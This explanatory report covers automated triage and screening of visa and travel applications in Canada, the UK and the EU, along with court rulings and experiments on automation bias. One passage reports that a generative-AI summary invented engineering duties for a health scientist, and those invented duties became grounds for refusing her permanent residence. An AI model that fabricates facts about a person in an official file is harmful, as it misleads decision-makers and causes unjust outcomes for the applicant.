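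Suppose 2,000 past applicants had steady jobs and had visited Canada before, and officers approved 1,980 of them (99%). If IRCC requires officers to have agreed in at least 98% of such cases, that pattern becomes a rule, and the software finds the next such applicant eligible. If officers had approved only 1,800 (90%), the next applicant would wait for an officer, even though most similar applicants are approved.

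In a brief to Parliament, Bellissimo Law Group says the model sorts applications into low, medium and high complexity. Low-complexity applicants receive the automatic finding, and an officer then checks their admissibility and makes the final decision. The officer can overturn the software's finding, according to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*. IRCC keeps the rules secret to prevent fraud.

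The tree learns from officers' past decisions, not from whether visitors went home. The selective labels problem arises here too, because IRCC cannot observe whether the people it refused would have overstayed. If officers used to refuse a certain kind of applicant too readily, the tree will find few patterns that reliably led to approval among them and will send them to the slower queues.

### Chinook

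Canadian debates about visa software often concern a different tool, Chinook, which is based on Microsoft Excel. It copies information from IRCC's case files into a spreadsheet, where an officer can see many applications on one screen and process them in batches. Officers can add "risk indicators" and flag particular words, and a notes generator supplies standard wording for refusals. When officers open Chinook, they see a warning that it does not replace reading the documents and that they should write their own note if the standard one does not fit.

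Chinook became public through the case of Abigail Ocran, a Ghanaian who had applied to study business at a college in Calgary. The Logic's *Internal IRCC tool to speed processing of immigration applications raises concerns* reports that her refusal letter gave two apparently contradictory reasons. When she challenged the refusal, an IRCC official revealed in an affidavit that officers had used Chinook since 2018, including on her application. Most immigration lawyers had never heard of it, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Lack of clarity on how immigration officials use automated tools*, and some founded a group to monitor such systems.

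IRCC says Chinook contains no AI and neither makes nor recommends decisions, which distinguishes it from the triage model. But even a simple spreadsheet can affect refusals. An officer who relies on a summary of the applicant's savings and job may miss the letter that explains the trip. According to testimony to Parliament on openparliament.ca, an IRCC manager of visa offices in the United States considered Chinook unsuitable there because each application presented unique circumstances that needed individual review. The witness worried that IRCC regarded applications from countries such as China and India as all alike.

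### How the system got level II

The Directive on Automated Decision-Making sets rules for Canadian federal departments. It covers systems that only assist an official as well as those that decide alone, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. From the start, the directive has included scores that a human decision-maker relies on, whereas in Europe it took the SCHUFA ruling to bring such scores under the law. The directive also protects foreigners outside Canada.

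Before using such a system, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that sorts systems into four levels, from I (little to no impact) to IV (very high impact). The current version has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce that risk, worth up to 77. A system's level depends on the percentage of the 169 risk points it receives, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*.

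| Level | Share of the maximum risk score |
|---|---|
| I | 0% to 25% |
| II | 26% to 50% |
| III | 51% to 75% |
| IV | 76% to 100% |

A department that scores at least 80% on the second group of questions can deduct 15% from its risk score. Departments fill in the form themselves and must choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. A department that has never checked for an effect on applicants can therefore get a lower risk score than one that has checked and found one.

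IRCC's visitor visa system received level II. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) gives a similar tool, which sorts work permit applications from people already in Canada, 52 risk points, or 31% of the current maximum. The department's answer that the stakes of the decisions were very high added four points. But its answers that the tool has "little to no impact" on applicants' rights, equality and dignity, health, and economic interests added only one point each. IRCC gave these low ratings because the tool can approve eligibility but can't refuse anyone or recommend a refusal.

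Even if each of the four effects had earned four points instead of its low rating of one, the total would have risen only to 64 points, or 38%, which is still level II. Level III requires about 86 points. Questions about data, such as how many sources the system draws on, account for 55 of the 169 available points, so even a much bleaker view of what happens to refused applicants might not change the result.

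At level II, departments must publish an expert review and a plain-language notice that they use the system. When they deny someone a benefit or service, they must explain the system's role, its output and the main factors in the decision. However, the level II requirements listed in the 2023 assessment state that "Decisions may be rendered without direct human involvement." IRCC chose to have officers make every refusal, which level II does not require.

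The National Research Council, a federal research agency, wrote its expert review of the visitor visa system in 2018, four years before IRCC extended the system worldwide. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) acknowledges that the review predates the directive and does not cover everything in it. The reviewers praised the decision tree as transparent but suggested testing more complex models. IRCC kept the tree because it was easier to explain.

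Other tools are not assessed at all. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* says that software which only assigns files to officers does not need an assessment, because it neither makes nor recommends a decision. On that basis, IRCC sorts study permit applications without one. The Treasury Board's guide covers systems that support a decision "at any point" in the process, which could include determining when a file reaches an officer and which officer receives it. IRCC lists the assessment of Chinook, its spreadsheet tool, as still in progress, although officers have used it since 2018.

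### The 2026 Toronto study

In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) at the University of Toronto compared these official documents with what applicants tell each other online. They found that only nine of the 65 risk questions require a written explanation, while most of the others require the department to tick a box. The visitor visa assessment mentions bias tests, audit trails and records of officers overriding the system, but it repeatedly notes that these materials are not public, so readers cannot check them.

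The researchers also collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration. A clustering program grouped the posts by topic, and the researchers then read the ones about visitor visas. They describe three asymmetries, or gaps between the official account and applicants' experience.

The first concerns knowledge. Officials and reviewers can inspect the decision tree, while applicants try to work out the criteria from other people's results. One post described a traveller who wanted a transit visa for a layover of about four hours. He had declared 1,500 Canadian dollars and was refused for insufficient finances. The poster asked, "Is this not enough?" The refusal letter did not include a figure or an example of adequate proof, which would have helped.

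The second asymmetry is jurisdictional. The assessment describes one system that applies the same rules to everyone, but applicants suspect that their passport, their visa office or an existing US visa changes how officers treat them. Because the rules are secret, applicants to Canada cannot tell whether they are right. Das and colleagues note that the assessment contains little about nationality. The UK Home Office dropped a tool that sorted visa applicants partly by nationality.

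The third asymmetry concerns time and relationships. IRCC rates the system's effects as moderate and reversible because a refused person can apply again. But one pregnant woman, whose parents had already been refused visas, wrote that her baby was due in November and she needed their help. A visa granted the following spring would come too late for the birth.

The study is better evidence of how little applicants know about the software than of how it affected them. About 5% of the collected posts, roughly 160, concerned visitor visas, and Reddit users may not resemble other applicants. The researchers could not retrieve deleted posts, which may include the most sensitive cases. The collection begins in June 2021, so some posts may predate the worldwide extension. The posts cannot show whether triage delayed or influenced a particular application, because applicants did not know how the software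 had sorted their applications.

### Whether automating only approvals can cause harm

The department's argument for triage is somewhat persuasive. In a statement to Parliament, published on openparliament.ca, the then immigration minister described triage as a way to find simple cases, such as applicants who have visited many times and followed the rules. Everyone else still gets the ordinary assessment. If triage changes nothing for them, the quick approvals help some applicants and hurt nobody.

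The quick approvals change the mix of applications that officers read. Suppose 1,000 people apply, and 800 of them would go home on time. The software approves 500 of those 800 because they have visited Canada before. Officers read the other 500 applications, including all 200 from people who would overstay.

Suppose that 20% of genuine visitors, whether first-time or returning, have a thin bank history, and that 60% of other applicants do.

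| | All applications in one pile | Officers' queue after the quick approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine visitors | 800 | 300 |
| People who would overstay | 200 | 200 |
| Genuine visitors with a thin bank history | 160 | 60 |
| People who would overstay and have a thin bank history | 120 | 120 |
| Chance that someone with a thin bank history is genuine | 57% | 33% |

An officer who approves anyone more likely than not to be a genuine visitor would accept a person with a thin bank history from the first pile but refuse the same person from the second. The 60 genuine visitors with thin histories in the second pile would be refused visas, although their files had not changed and the software had refused nobody.

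The harm in this example arises when officers judge a file by what they usually see. After months of reading only difficult cases, an officer may expect problems in the next one. Sorting would make no difference with an officer who already gave full weight to previous visits, because that officer would have treated these 60 people as riskier from the beginning.

IRCC has tried to prevent this. According to Das and colleagues, officers do not learn the rules or see the system's analysis of a visitor visa application. For the work permit tool, they do see each file's triage result, but the manual states that the result does not indicate risk. Both measures are meant to reduce automation bias. Officers can still notice that nearly every file in a queue is complicated.

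Sorting could also help the people in the slower queue by giving officers more time for their files. IRCC reports in *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) that its software makes the eligibility check 87% faster for simple files. Suppose the check used to take ten minutes for each of the 1,000 applications. The 500 simple ones would now take 1.3 minutes each, and officers could spend almost 19 minutes on each of the others. This works only if IRCC keeps the same number of officers on the same number of files. IRCC wanted the system partly to cope with growing numbers of applications, so officers may have spent the saved time on new files.

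As a quality check, IRCC has officers fully review a share of the applications that the software has selected for approval. These reviews can reveal people the software should not have approved, but not safe applicants whom it left in the slower ordinary queue. To find them, IRCC could compare refusal rates for similar applicants before and after it introduced triage in their country, or randomly send some simple files to the ordinary queue and see how often officers refuse them.

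Past study permit decisions give a reason to check Canada's visitor visa triage for racial bias. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports that in 2022 a parliamentary committee examined why approval rates for French-speaking Africans seeking study permits had fallen as low as 27%, and concluded that racial bias was a factor. IRCC's study permit triage uses only rules written by officers, but a model trained on visitor visa decisions with a similar bias would give the disfavoured group fewer quick approvals. No independent review has checked whether this happens in the visitor visa system.

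### Two minutes per file

In New Canadian Media's article, immigration lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed says, citing internal IRCC figures, that officers spend less than two minutes reviewing each temporary resident application. The article does not identify the document or explain what the time includes. *Probing automation in Canada's immigration processes* (Zyfi, 2023), a set of conference slides about Chinook, gives an average of 11 minutes but does not explain how it was measured.

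Even if the lower figure is right, it is only an average. If officers spent 30 seconds on the 60% of files that the software had already found eligible, and four minutes on the rest, the average would be 1.9 minutes. Four minutes is twice the headline figure, but it may still be too short to read bank statements, employment letters and an account of the trip. IRCC could settle this by publishing separate average times for refusals and approvals.

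IRCC's reply in the article does not address the two minutes. The department says that it trains officers to assess applications fairly and consistently whatever the country of origin, and that its tools are "primarily rules-based" and do not make or alter decisions. That is hard to reconcile with its own website, where it lists the visitor visa model under "Automated decision making" and says that the model approves eligibility. Machine learning also produced some of the rules.

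Ziaie Moayyed argues that officers who see a high-risk flag start looking for reasons to refuse. She has little direct evidence for this, having seen such flags in officers' notes only a handful of times in thousands of cases. Another immigration lawyer, Yameena Ansari, told New Canadian Media that the records applicants can request contain no simple note of whether triage played a role, and that there is no formal procedure for challenging a triage result.

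### What the Federal Court has decided

A refused applicant can ask Canada's Federal Court for judicial review. The court considers whether the process was fair and the officer's decision was reasonable, not whether the person deserves a visa. If it finds a problem with either, it usually sends the application back for another officer to decide. Under the Supreme Court's 2019 judgment in *Vavilov*, a reasonable decision must be justified, transparent and intelligible.

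Applicants who challenged the software itself have lost. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) reviews the main cases. In *Haghshenas* (2023), a man argued that AI, through the Chinook software, had helped to refuse his work permit. Justice Brown found that an officer had made the decision, and held that the use of AI does not determine whether a decision is reasonable. In *Raja* (2023), the applicant argued that Chinook produced notes too quickly for a fair assessment. Justice Ahmed rejected this because the applicant had not shown that the tool made the officer overlook anything important.

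Applicants succeed in court when the officer's reasons ignore their evidence. *Safarian* (2023) concerned a study permit refusal written mostly in standard phrases that appeared to come from Chinook. Justice Grammond accepted that officers may use standard phrases, but set the refusal aside because the reasons were illogical. In *Khosravi* (2023), a student had explained in some detail why she wanted to change career, and the officer did not meaningfully respond. The judge did not find that Chinook had caused the mistake, but he warned that a decision may be unreasonable if a tool shows the officer only part of the application.

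These rulings let an applicant win without knowing how the software works. For example, someone who wrote three pages about a study plan can point out that the refusal never mentions it. The same approach applies when nobody disputes the software. *Canada Visa Refusal Overturned After Officer Ignored Key Evidence* (Singh, 2026) describes a visitor visa case in which the court set aside a refusal because the officer had not properly addressed important evidence.

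The approach protects applicants less when the officer's reasons look adequate. Suppose a risk indicator leads an officer to doubt an honest applicant, and the officer writes a plausible paragraph about weak family ties. After *Haghshenas* and *Raja*, the applicant would have to show how the tool influenced the refusal. The indicator would be the best evidence, but IRCC may have deleted it.

The court noticed this problem in *Mehrara* (2024), which involved a study permit and a related visitor visa. Justice Battista set the refusal aside because the officer doubted the logic of a study plan without addressing the detailed evidence for it. He could see this without Chinook's records, and he did not find the use of the tool unfair. But he cautioned that systematically deleting the material it generates may not be best practice, particularly where there are risk indicators. His remark does not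 oblige IRCC to keep that material.

In *Fair Process*, Tao (2025) argues that courts struggle to review these decisions because they do not understand how software has changed the way officers make them. Tao, an immigration lawyer who helped bring Chinook to public attention, wants Parliament to write procedural protections into immigration law so that officers make fewer mistakes. That would help the many applicants who never sue. Judicial review is expensive, and a tourist or a grandparent may decide the trip isn't worth a lawsuit.

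Successfully challenging a refusal does not guarantee a visa. In a December 2025 letter to IRCC, the Canadian Immigration Lawyers Association (CILA, 2025) complained that officers increasingly refuse applications again on the same grounds after a court or the government's own lawyers have set the first refusal aside. CILA represents lawyers whose clients have been refused, and its letter gives no figures on how often this happens.

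### The refusal of Kémy Adé

In February 2026 IRCC refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a French health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing who worked at McMaster University in Ontario. The refusal letter said that her job did not match the Canadian work experience she had claimed. It listed her duties as including wiring control circuits, making panels for robots, writing programs and fixing faults. *When AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026), citing the Toronto Star's reporting, recounts that she had never done such work or claimed to.

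According to a disclaimer in the letter, generative AI had supported the processing of her application, but an officer had verified all the generated content and the AI had not made or recommended the decision. The Star believed this was the first time IRCC had explicitly acknowledged generative AI in a refusal. The department told reporters that a human officer had made the decision, according to Peoples Gazette's *Canada rejects Nigerian’s permanent residence application* (2026).

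In November 2024 the department told Parliament that it did not use "any external generative AI tools, such as ChatGPT" to support decisions on applications (openparliament.ca, 2024). This does not rule out a tool that IRCC runs itself, and the department may have changed its practice by 2026. It has since said that officers are not allowed to use generative AI when deciding an application. All these statements could be accurate if the software only summarised Adé's file. But the summary supplied the reason for refusing her, so an officer who accepted it without opening her employment letter in effect let the software decide the case.

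Her case is separate from visitor visa triage. It shows a failure that a decision tree cannot produce, because if-then rules can put a scientist in the wrong queue but cannot invent a job for her. The officer's verification should have caught the error, because the generated duties bore no resemblance to her actual ones. Her lawyer, Luka Vukelic, said he could not understand how any human being could have made the decision and wanted to see what the officer had seen.

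Adé could challenge the refusal because the letter was specific. It said she built robot panels, which she could see at once was wrong. If the officer had used a standard sentence, such as "your experience does not meet the requirements", she might have blamed her own paperwork. The disclosure that AI was used helped to explain the mistake, but she needed the false details to prove it.

Vukelic asked IRCC to reconsider, and the department reopened the file. Press coverage has not reported whether it granted her permanent residence. If it refuses her again, she could go to the Federal Court, where invented facts would be strong grounds for review. *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a judge of that court found that a refugee adjudicator's reliance on a "phantom" citation had undermined a decision to remove a man's refugee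 status.

Other applicants may find it harder to get their files reopened than Adé, who had a lawyer, an obvious mistake to point to and coverage in a national newspaper. CILA's letter says that officers fail to answer reconsideration requests even when a lawyer has clearly identified an error of fact or law.

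## Visa and travel screening in the United Kingdom and the European Union

From 2015 to 2020 the UK Home Office, which is responsible for immigration, used software that staff called the streaming tool to grade visa applications green, amber or red. Officials gave the red ones the most scrutiny. Canada's triage model identifies applicants for quick approval, but the streaming tool also singled out applicants for suspicion, partly because of their nationality.

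### The streaming tool

The Home Office said it "only used [the tool] to allocate applications, not to decide them" (Palmiotto, 2024, *When Is a Decision Automated?*). Official inspectors had warned in 2017 that the tool might in practice make the decisions. Years later, during another inspection, a Home Office manager told inspectors that under the old system "red was refuse and green was issue" (Neal, 2023, *An inspection of visit visa operations*).

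In 2020, the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, and Foxglove, a non-profit group that brings cases about technology, challenged the tool in court. They argued that it was irrational and discriminated by race, which in British equality law includes nationality. The law does let a minister authorise closer checks on particular nationalities, and the Home Office had such an authorisation. JCWI's barristers said that applicants with "suspect" nationalities waited longer and were much more likely to be refused, according to Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge*.

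According to Civil Service World's *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge*, JCWI also said the tool created a feedback loop, in which biased visa statistics kept the same countries on the list of suspect nationalities. Suppose 10,000 people from each of two countries apply, and the Home Office lists any nationality for which it refuses more than 3% of applicants over false documents.

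| | Unlisted nationality | Listed nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with false documents | 500 | 500 |
| Share of these that officials detect | 40% | 80% |
| Refusals over false documents | 200 (2%) | 400 (4%) |
| Result | Stays off the list | Stays on the list |

The two groups are equally honest, but officials refuse more people from the group they check more closely. An unlisted country would join the list only if more than 7.5% of its applicants used false documents (40% of 7.5% is 3%). A listed country would leave only if the share fell below 3.75%. One bad year could therefore put a country on the list and keep it there long after its applicants were no worse than anyone else's. The list is unfair even though every refusal in this example is correct. If suspicious officials also refuse some honest people, getting off the list becomes even harder. The Home Office could prevent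 this by checking a random sample from every nationality equally closely and basing the list on those results alone.

The Home Office never released full details of the tool, so outsiders could not measure how strong the loop was. On 3 August 2020 government lawyers told Foxglove that the department would stop using the tool, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration "Streaming Tool" before Judicial Review* (2020). Their letter promised to consider the use of nationality in a redesign but did not accept JCWI's claims, as PoliticsHome's *Home Office to end use of racist algorithm for UK visa decisions* reports. No judge ruled on the case. The withdrawal protected people who applied later but left earlier refusals in place.

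### What the Home Office uses now

The first replacement used four questions for visitors, none about nationality. Staff checked whether the applicant had recently travelled to or lived in certain countries, would spend no more than 10% of their annual income on the trip, had worked for the past two years (or had a sponsor who had), and planned to stay less than a month. Applicants who met three of the four criteria went to a junior official. In October 2021 the Home Office brought back a list of nationalities for closer checks, and a month later it adopted a partly automated system, the Complexity Application Routing Solution (CARS).

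The Home Office's *Complexity application routing solution (visits)* (2023) describes how CARS sorts visit visa applications in three steps. CARS first checks for a match with a risk profile, or with phone numbers and email addresses from past frauds. A profile might cover first-time travellers of a listed nationality who work for a certain employer, because earlier applicants from that employer submitted forged bank statements. CARS then checks for one strong sign for or against the applicant, such as a history of visiting the UK and leaving on time, or a criminal record. If it finds neither, it checks for nine favourable attributes. An applicant with three of them, at least one of which must be easy to verify, goes into the simple queue.

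Junior officials handle the simple queue. They can approve an application but not refuse it, and must refer any doubts to a more senior colleague. The Home Office says that CARS is neither automated decision-making nor machine learning. It publishes the steps CARS follows but removes the lists of attributes, so applicants cannot tell which queue they are likely to join.

The Home Office has extended CARS to students. In April 2025, it also extended the tool to refugees' relatives and to people applying for marriage and family visas. According to its *Complexity application routing solution (family migration)* (2025), the family version ignores nationality, but applicants usually need all 11 favourable attributes to join the simple queue.

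Neal, then the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, examined CARS for visitors in late 2022 and early 2023. He found that it appeared to comply with equality law and that officials generally decided cases on their merits. CARS had correctly sorted 96 of 100 sampled applications. In Croydon, London, it helped staff find 80 to 100 forgeries in one week, notably more than before.

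He also found 41 profiles, covering 21 nationalities, that sent people to the complex queue, where they waited longer. One covered everyone of a certain nationality who applied for a six-month visa at a particular centre. The Home Office justified this profile by pointing out that about 6% of matching applicants had claimed asylum after getting a visa, but the other 94% had not, and claiming asylum is not dishonest.

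Some problems arose from how staff used the software, and a refused applicant would have no way of discovering them. Staff in Croydon had to enter 70 applications a day, and one member of an entry team told inspectors that "we are just looking for trigger words". In Liverpool a team leader had told staff to leave out income from relatives or investments, so CARS could treat an applicant as poorer than their form showed. Another office ignored the software's results for applicants from certain visa centres and sent them all to senior officials.

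The feedback loop could also continue under CARS. When Neal reported, a nationality could go on the list because many of its citizens had claimed asylum or because officials had refused many of them under the rules on deception. Refusals for deception rise when officials look harder for it. The Home Office tells its visa offices to take a random sample of at least 10% of the people they approve and check whether they obey the terms of their visas. Those checks are better evidence because the sample is random, but they can't show how refused applicants would have behaved.

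Recent criticism has focused mostly on other Home Office systems. In August 2025 the campaign group Privacy International complained to the data protection regulator about software that recommends migrants for enforcement action. The Home Office's own 2025 trial of a language model that summarises asylum interviews found that 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript. This matters for visas because a summary can introduce a false reason for a refusal, as it did for Kémy Adé in Canada. In May 2026 a minister said the department does not use AI to make or support decisions on visa sponsorship (Tapp (2026), in *Visas*), but his answer did not cover visitors.

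### Automated decisions under the 2025 Act

After leaving the EU, the UK kept the general ban in the GDPR's Article 22 on solely automated decisions that significantly affect people. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that ban with conditions that have been in force since February 2026.

Organisations in the UK previously had to fit one of Article 22's three exceptions to make fully automated decisions. They can now rely on almost any legal basis for using personal data, including their own legitimate interests. The stricter rule now applies only to sensitive data, such as health, religion or ethnic origin, which does not include nationality. An employer with 60 applications may now use automatic rejections in the UK, but would struggle to justify them under EU law.

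The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them give their side, obtain human intervention, and contest the result. An applicant can therefore get a human review only by asking for it after the software has refused them.

A decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved. The Act requires organisations to consider how far the decision relied on profiling, but it does not specify how long the person must spend or which documents they must read. Ministers can add detail through regulations. Suppose one official reads an applicant's bank statements and sometimes overrules the software, while another confirms 300 of its refusals a day without opening a file. The second official's work should not count as meaningful involvement, but an applicant would need the organisation's records to prove how the official worked. UK courts can consider the EU ruling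 that SCHUFA's credit score was itself a decision, but they do not have to follow it.

The Act does little for visa applicants, because officials still make the refusals and CARS only sorts the files. But it changes data protection law so that the Home Office no longer needs a specific law to let software refuse visas on its own, as long as the four safeguards are in place. Another rule lets the department withhold personal data if releasing it would be likely to harm immigration control.

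Visitors refused a UK visa usually cannot appeal. They can pay to apply again, or seek judicial review within three months. As in Canada, the judge considers only whether the decision was lawful. Travellers who do not need a visa must get an Electronic Travel Authorisation. If the Home Office refuses it, they cannot appeal but can apply for a visa.

### How ETIAS will screen travellers

The EU plans a similar permit, the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), for people who can visit without a visa, including British, American and Brazilian citizens. The EU had planned to start ETIAS in late 2026 but has removed that date from its website, and a launch is unlikely before 2027, according to *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites* (Corry, 2026). The EU wants its new border database, the Entry/Exit System, to run reliably first. Corry also reports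 more than 150 fraudulent or misleading websites, some of which copy the design of official EU sites.

Karaiskou and Vavoula, in *Extrajudicial and Judicial Remedies in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, explain the procedure in detail. Travellers will fill in an online form about their identity, education, occupation, criminal convictions, and any past removal order or travel to a war zone. The software will then make three kinds of check:

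- It will compare the form with EU, Europol and Interpol databases, which include entry bans and stolen passports.
- It will search a watchlist of people whom the authorities suspect of terrorism or serious crime, or think likely to commit such offences.
- It will apply screening rules, which link combinations of age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation to a risk of crime, illegal immigration or epidemic disease.

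If nothing matches, the software will issue the permit automatically. Any match will go to the ETIAS Central Unit at Frontex, the EU's border agency, where staff will check that it is correct and pass confirmed matches to a national unit in a member state. That unit must refuse the traveller for certain alerts, such as an entry ban. In all other cases an official must assess the person individually and may ask for documents or, exceptionally, an interview. The law forbids automatic refusal based on a screening rule.

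Only approvals will therefore be fully automated. Whether humans really decide refusals will depend on how often officials approve a traveller despite a hit. If they almost always refuse, a traveller could cite the SCHUFA ruling. However, Palmiotto expects courts to find the ruling hard to apply outside credit scoring, where the evidence was unusually clear.

Both the databases and the rules can produce wrongful hits. Karaiskou and Vavoula cite spelling mistakes and wrong birth dates in EU records, and governments that have misused Interpol notices against political opponents. The screening rules draw partly on past refusals of entry and of ETIAS permits, so they could create the same feedback loop as the UK's nationality list. They also draw on overstay records, which don't depend on how closely officials examined each application but cover only the people they admitted.

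Some safeguards apply without any action by the traveller. The EU must review the risks on which the screening rules are based at least every six months, and a board of data protection and fundamental rights bodies will advise on the rules' effects. But large EU migration databases have until the end of 2030 to comply with the AI Act.

### The reasons for a refusal

The national unit must email a refused traveller a standard form that names the unit, gives a ground for the refusal and explains how to appeal. Some grounds are clear, such as missing an interview, but others identify only a security, illegal immigration or epidemic risk. The official must also write an explanation in a free-text box.

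In 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that ticking a ground on a visa refusal form is not enough, because applicants must learn the essence of the reasons. In a 2022 case about screening airline passengers, it held that people must be able to understand how the screening criteria work, though not necessarily what they are, so that they can decide whether to go to court. The court hearing their case must normally be able to see all the evidence.

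Karaiskou and Vavoula doubt that the form will meet this standard when the hit came from a screening rule, because the rules will be secret and the form does not have to disclose that profiling was used. They want the form to state whether a hit came from a rule or a database record and, if it came from a record, which database.

People who need a visa will face similar screening under a planned upgrade to the EU's Visa Information System, although an official will examine every application. The visa refusal form is a weaker safeguard, because four of its standard grounds could conceal a match with a risk profile and officials apparently do not have to fill in the space for remarks.

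### Contesting a refusal from abroad

The traveller must appeal in the country whose unit refused them, usually the one that supplied the data behind the hit, and under that country's law. Suppose a Brazilian woman wants to spend a week in Lisbon, but her form matches a record that Poland entered. A Polish unit refuses her, so she has to appeal in Poland, a country she never intended to visit. If she thinks the record is wrong, she can also ask for a correction, which different authorities handle.

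| What she wants to challenge | Where she starts | Where she goes next |
|---|---|---|
| The refusal | An appeal in Poland | Depends on Polish law |
| Her ETIAS data, through the national unit | The Polish unit, which has 30 days to reply | Poland's data protection authority or courts |
| Her ETIAS data, through the Central Unit | Frontex, which has 30 days to reply | The European Data Protection Supervisor or the EU's courts |

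The Central Unit gives travellers one place to write to, whichever country is responsible. Karaiskou and Vavoula fear that if it receives many requests, it will forward them in bulk to the national units without considering them, which would remove much of the benefit. Correcting the data doesn't overturn a refusal, so a refused traveller would still have to apply again or win an appeal.

Language is a smaller problem when applying than when appealing. Travellers can complete the form in any official EU language, and a national unit that asks for more documents should normally accept English, French or German. But an appeal follows national procedure, which may mean finding a local lawyer and paying for translations. The permit will cost €20, according to Which?'s *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos*, although Corry gives the original fee of €7. Few people would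 hire a lawyer over a fee that small unless a job or a relative depended on the trip. The appeal could also end after the planned travel date.

Experience with existing EU systems suggests that few applicants will ask to see their data or appeal against a refusal. Applicants made only a few dozen requests to see their data in the Visa Information System between September 2011 and December 2015, though the system was still being introduced. In a survey of about 570 visa applicants, only 11% said the application form had told them how the authorities would use their data. Few people appeal when they are refused a short-stay visa, according to Verfassungsblog's *Digital Visas Risk Deepening Discriminatory Borders* (2025), and some stop applying because they fear that another refusal will count against them.

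The remedies should work best for someone with a wrong record, such as a traveller whose passport the police mistakenly listed as stolen. That person can prove the error with a document, and the correction will help with later applications. A traveller who matches a screening rule has nothing to correct, because their age, nationality and occupation are accurate. They can send evidence of a job and a return ticket to the official, but without knowing the rule they have to guess which suspicion to answer. A second application will probably produce the same hit unless the EU has changed the rule.

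## Experiments on whether human reviewers correct a machine

The rules on visas, welfare and credit in the earlier cases mostly rely on a person who can overrule the software. In hiring, 80% of organisations that use AI tools said they reject nobody without human review, according to a survey cited in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). Researchers have tested whether such reviewers catch a machine's mistakes, first in online experiments and more recently in real offices.

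### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two forms of automation bias, the tendency to follow software against one's own better judgement. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. A recruiter might reject an applicant whom the software graded "low", even though the applicant's CV lists every skill in the advertisement. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. An official might miss a forged payslip because the software had not flagged the file.

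Reviewers can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. A loan officer who has once seen a score turn out wrong may ignore the scores afterwards, even if they predict repayment better than the officer does. This can harm applicants too, because the officer may replace a fair score with personal prejudice.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, largely because they were overconfident in their own judgement. The same participants also put in less effort when the AI seemed confident.

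### Choosing job candidates with a biased recommender

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, a 2025 experiment, Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people in the United States to screen CVs. Each participant read a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men, all four with similar qualifications. The researchers included a clearly unqualified fifth candidate to check that participants were paying attention and to hide the study's purpose.

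Participants completed four rounds. They worked without AI in the first, then saw recommendations that were balanced, moderately biased or severely biased, in random order. The moderate bias either imitated the bias of real language models or reversed it. A severely biased system recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other. Half of the 16 jobs were well paid, such as computer systems analyst, and half were badly paid, such as housekeeper.

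The table shows the estimated chance that a participant chose more white candidates than others.

| AI recommendations | Well-paid jobs | Badly paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favoured white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favoured the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Recommended only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Recommended only the other group | 9% | 14% |

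When the AI was moderately biased, participants favoured white candidates about as often as it did. They departed from its recommendations significantly only when the bias was severe, and even then they followed them most of the time. People who rated the recommendations as poor still changed their choices. For well-paid jobs, they were 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates when the AI recommended only non-white candidates.

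The researchers also tested a possible remedy, an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Companies use similar tests in bias training. Participants who took it before screening chose candidates who defied the stereotype about 13% more often, although none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

These results may exaggerate how readily recruiters follow a biased recommendation. The participants were paid a flat fee for an online task, and many had little or no hiring experience. The four qualified candidates were also about equally good, so the recommendation could act as a tie-breaker. Accepting it was reasonable in any single round, and the bias was visible only to someone comparing many rounds. Real recruiters who check one application at a time also cannot see that the software favours a group.

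### Professionals who trusted their own preferences

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found a different pattern among 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance. They also received a small sum that tripled in value and decided how much to return to the lender.

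The researchers used the results to train two kinds of model. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score, and the "generic" models also used gender and nationality. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times. Of the 1,411 professionals, 460 worked alone, 474 saw grades from a fair model and 477 saw grades from a generic model. The researchers told the last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate. The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who solved more sums or repaid more money.

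Participants made little use of the AI models and followed the fair ones no more than the generic ones. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, so Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion.

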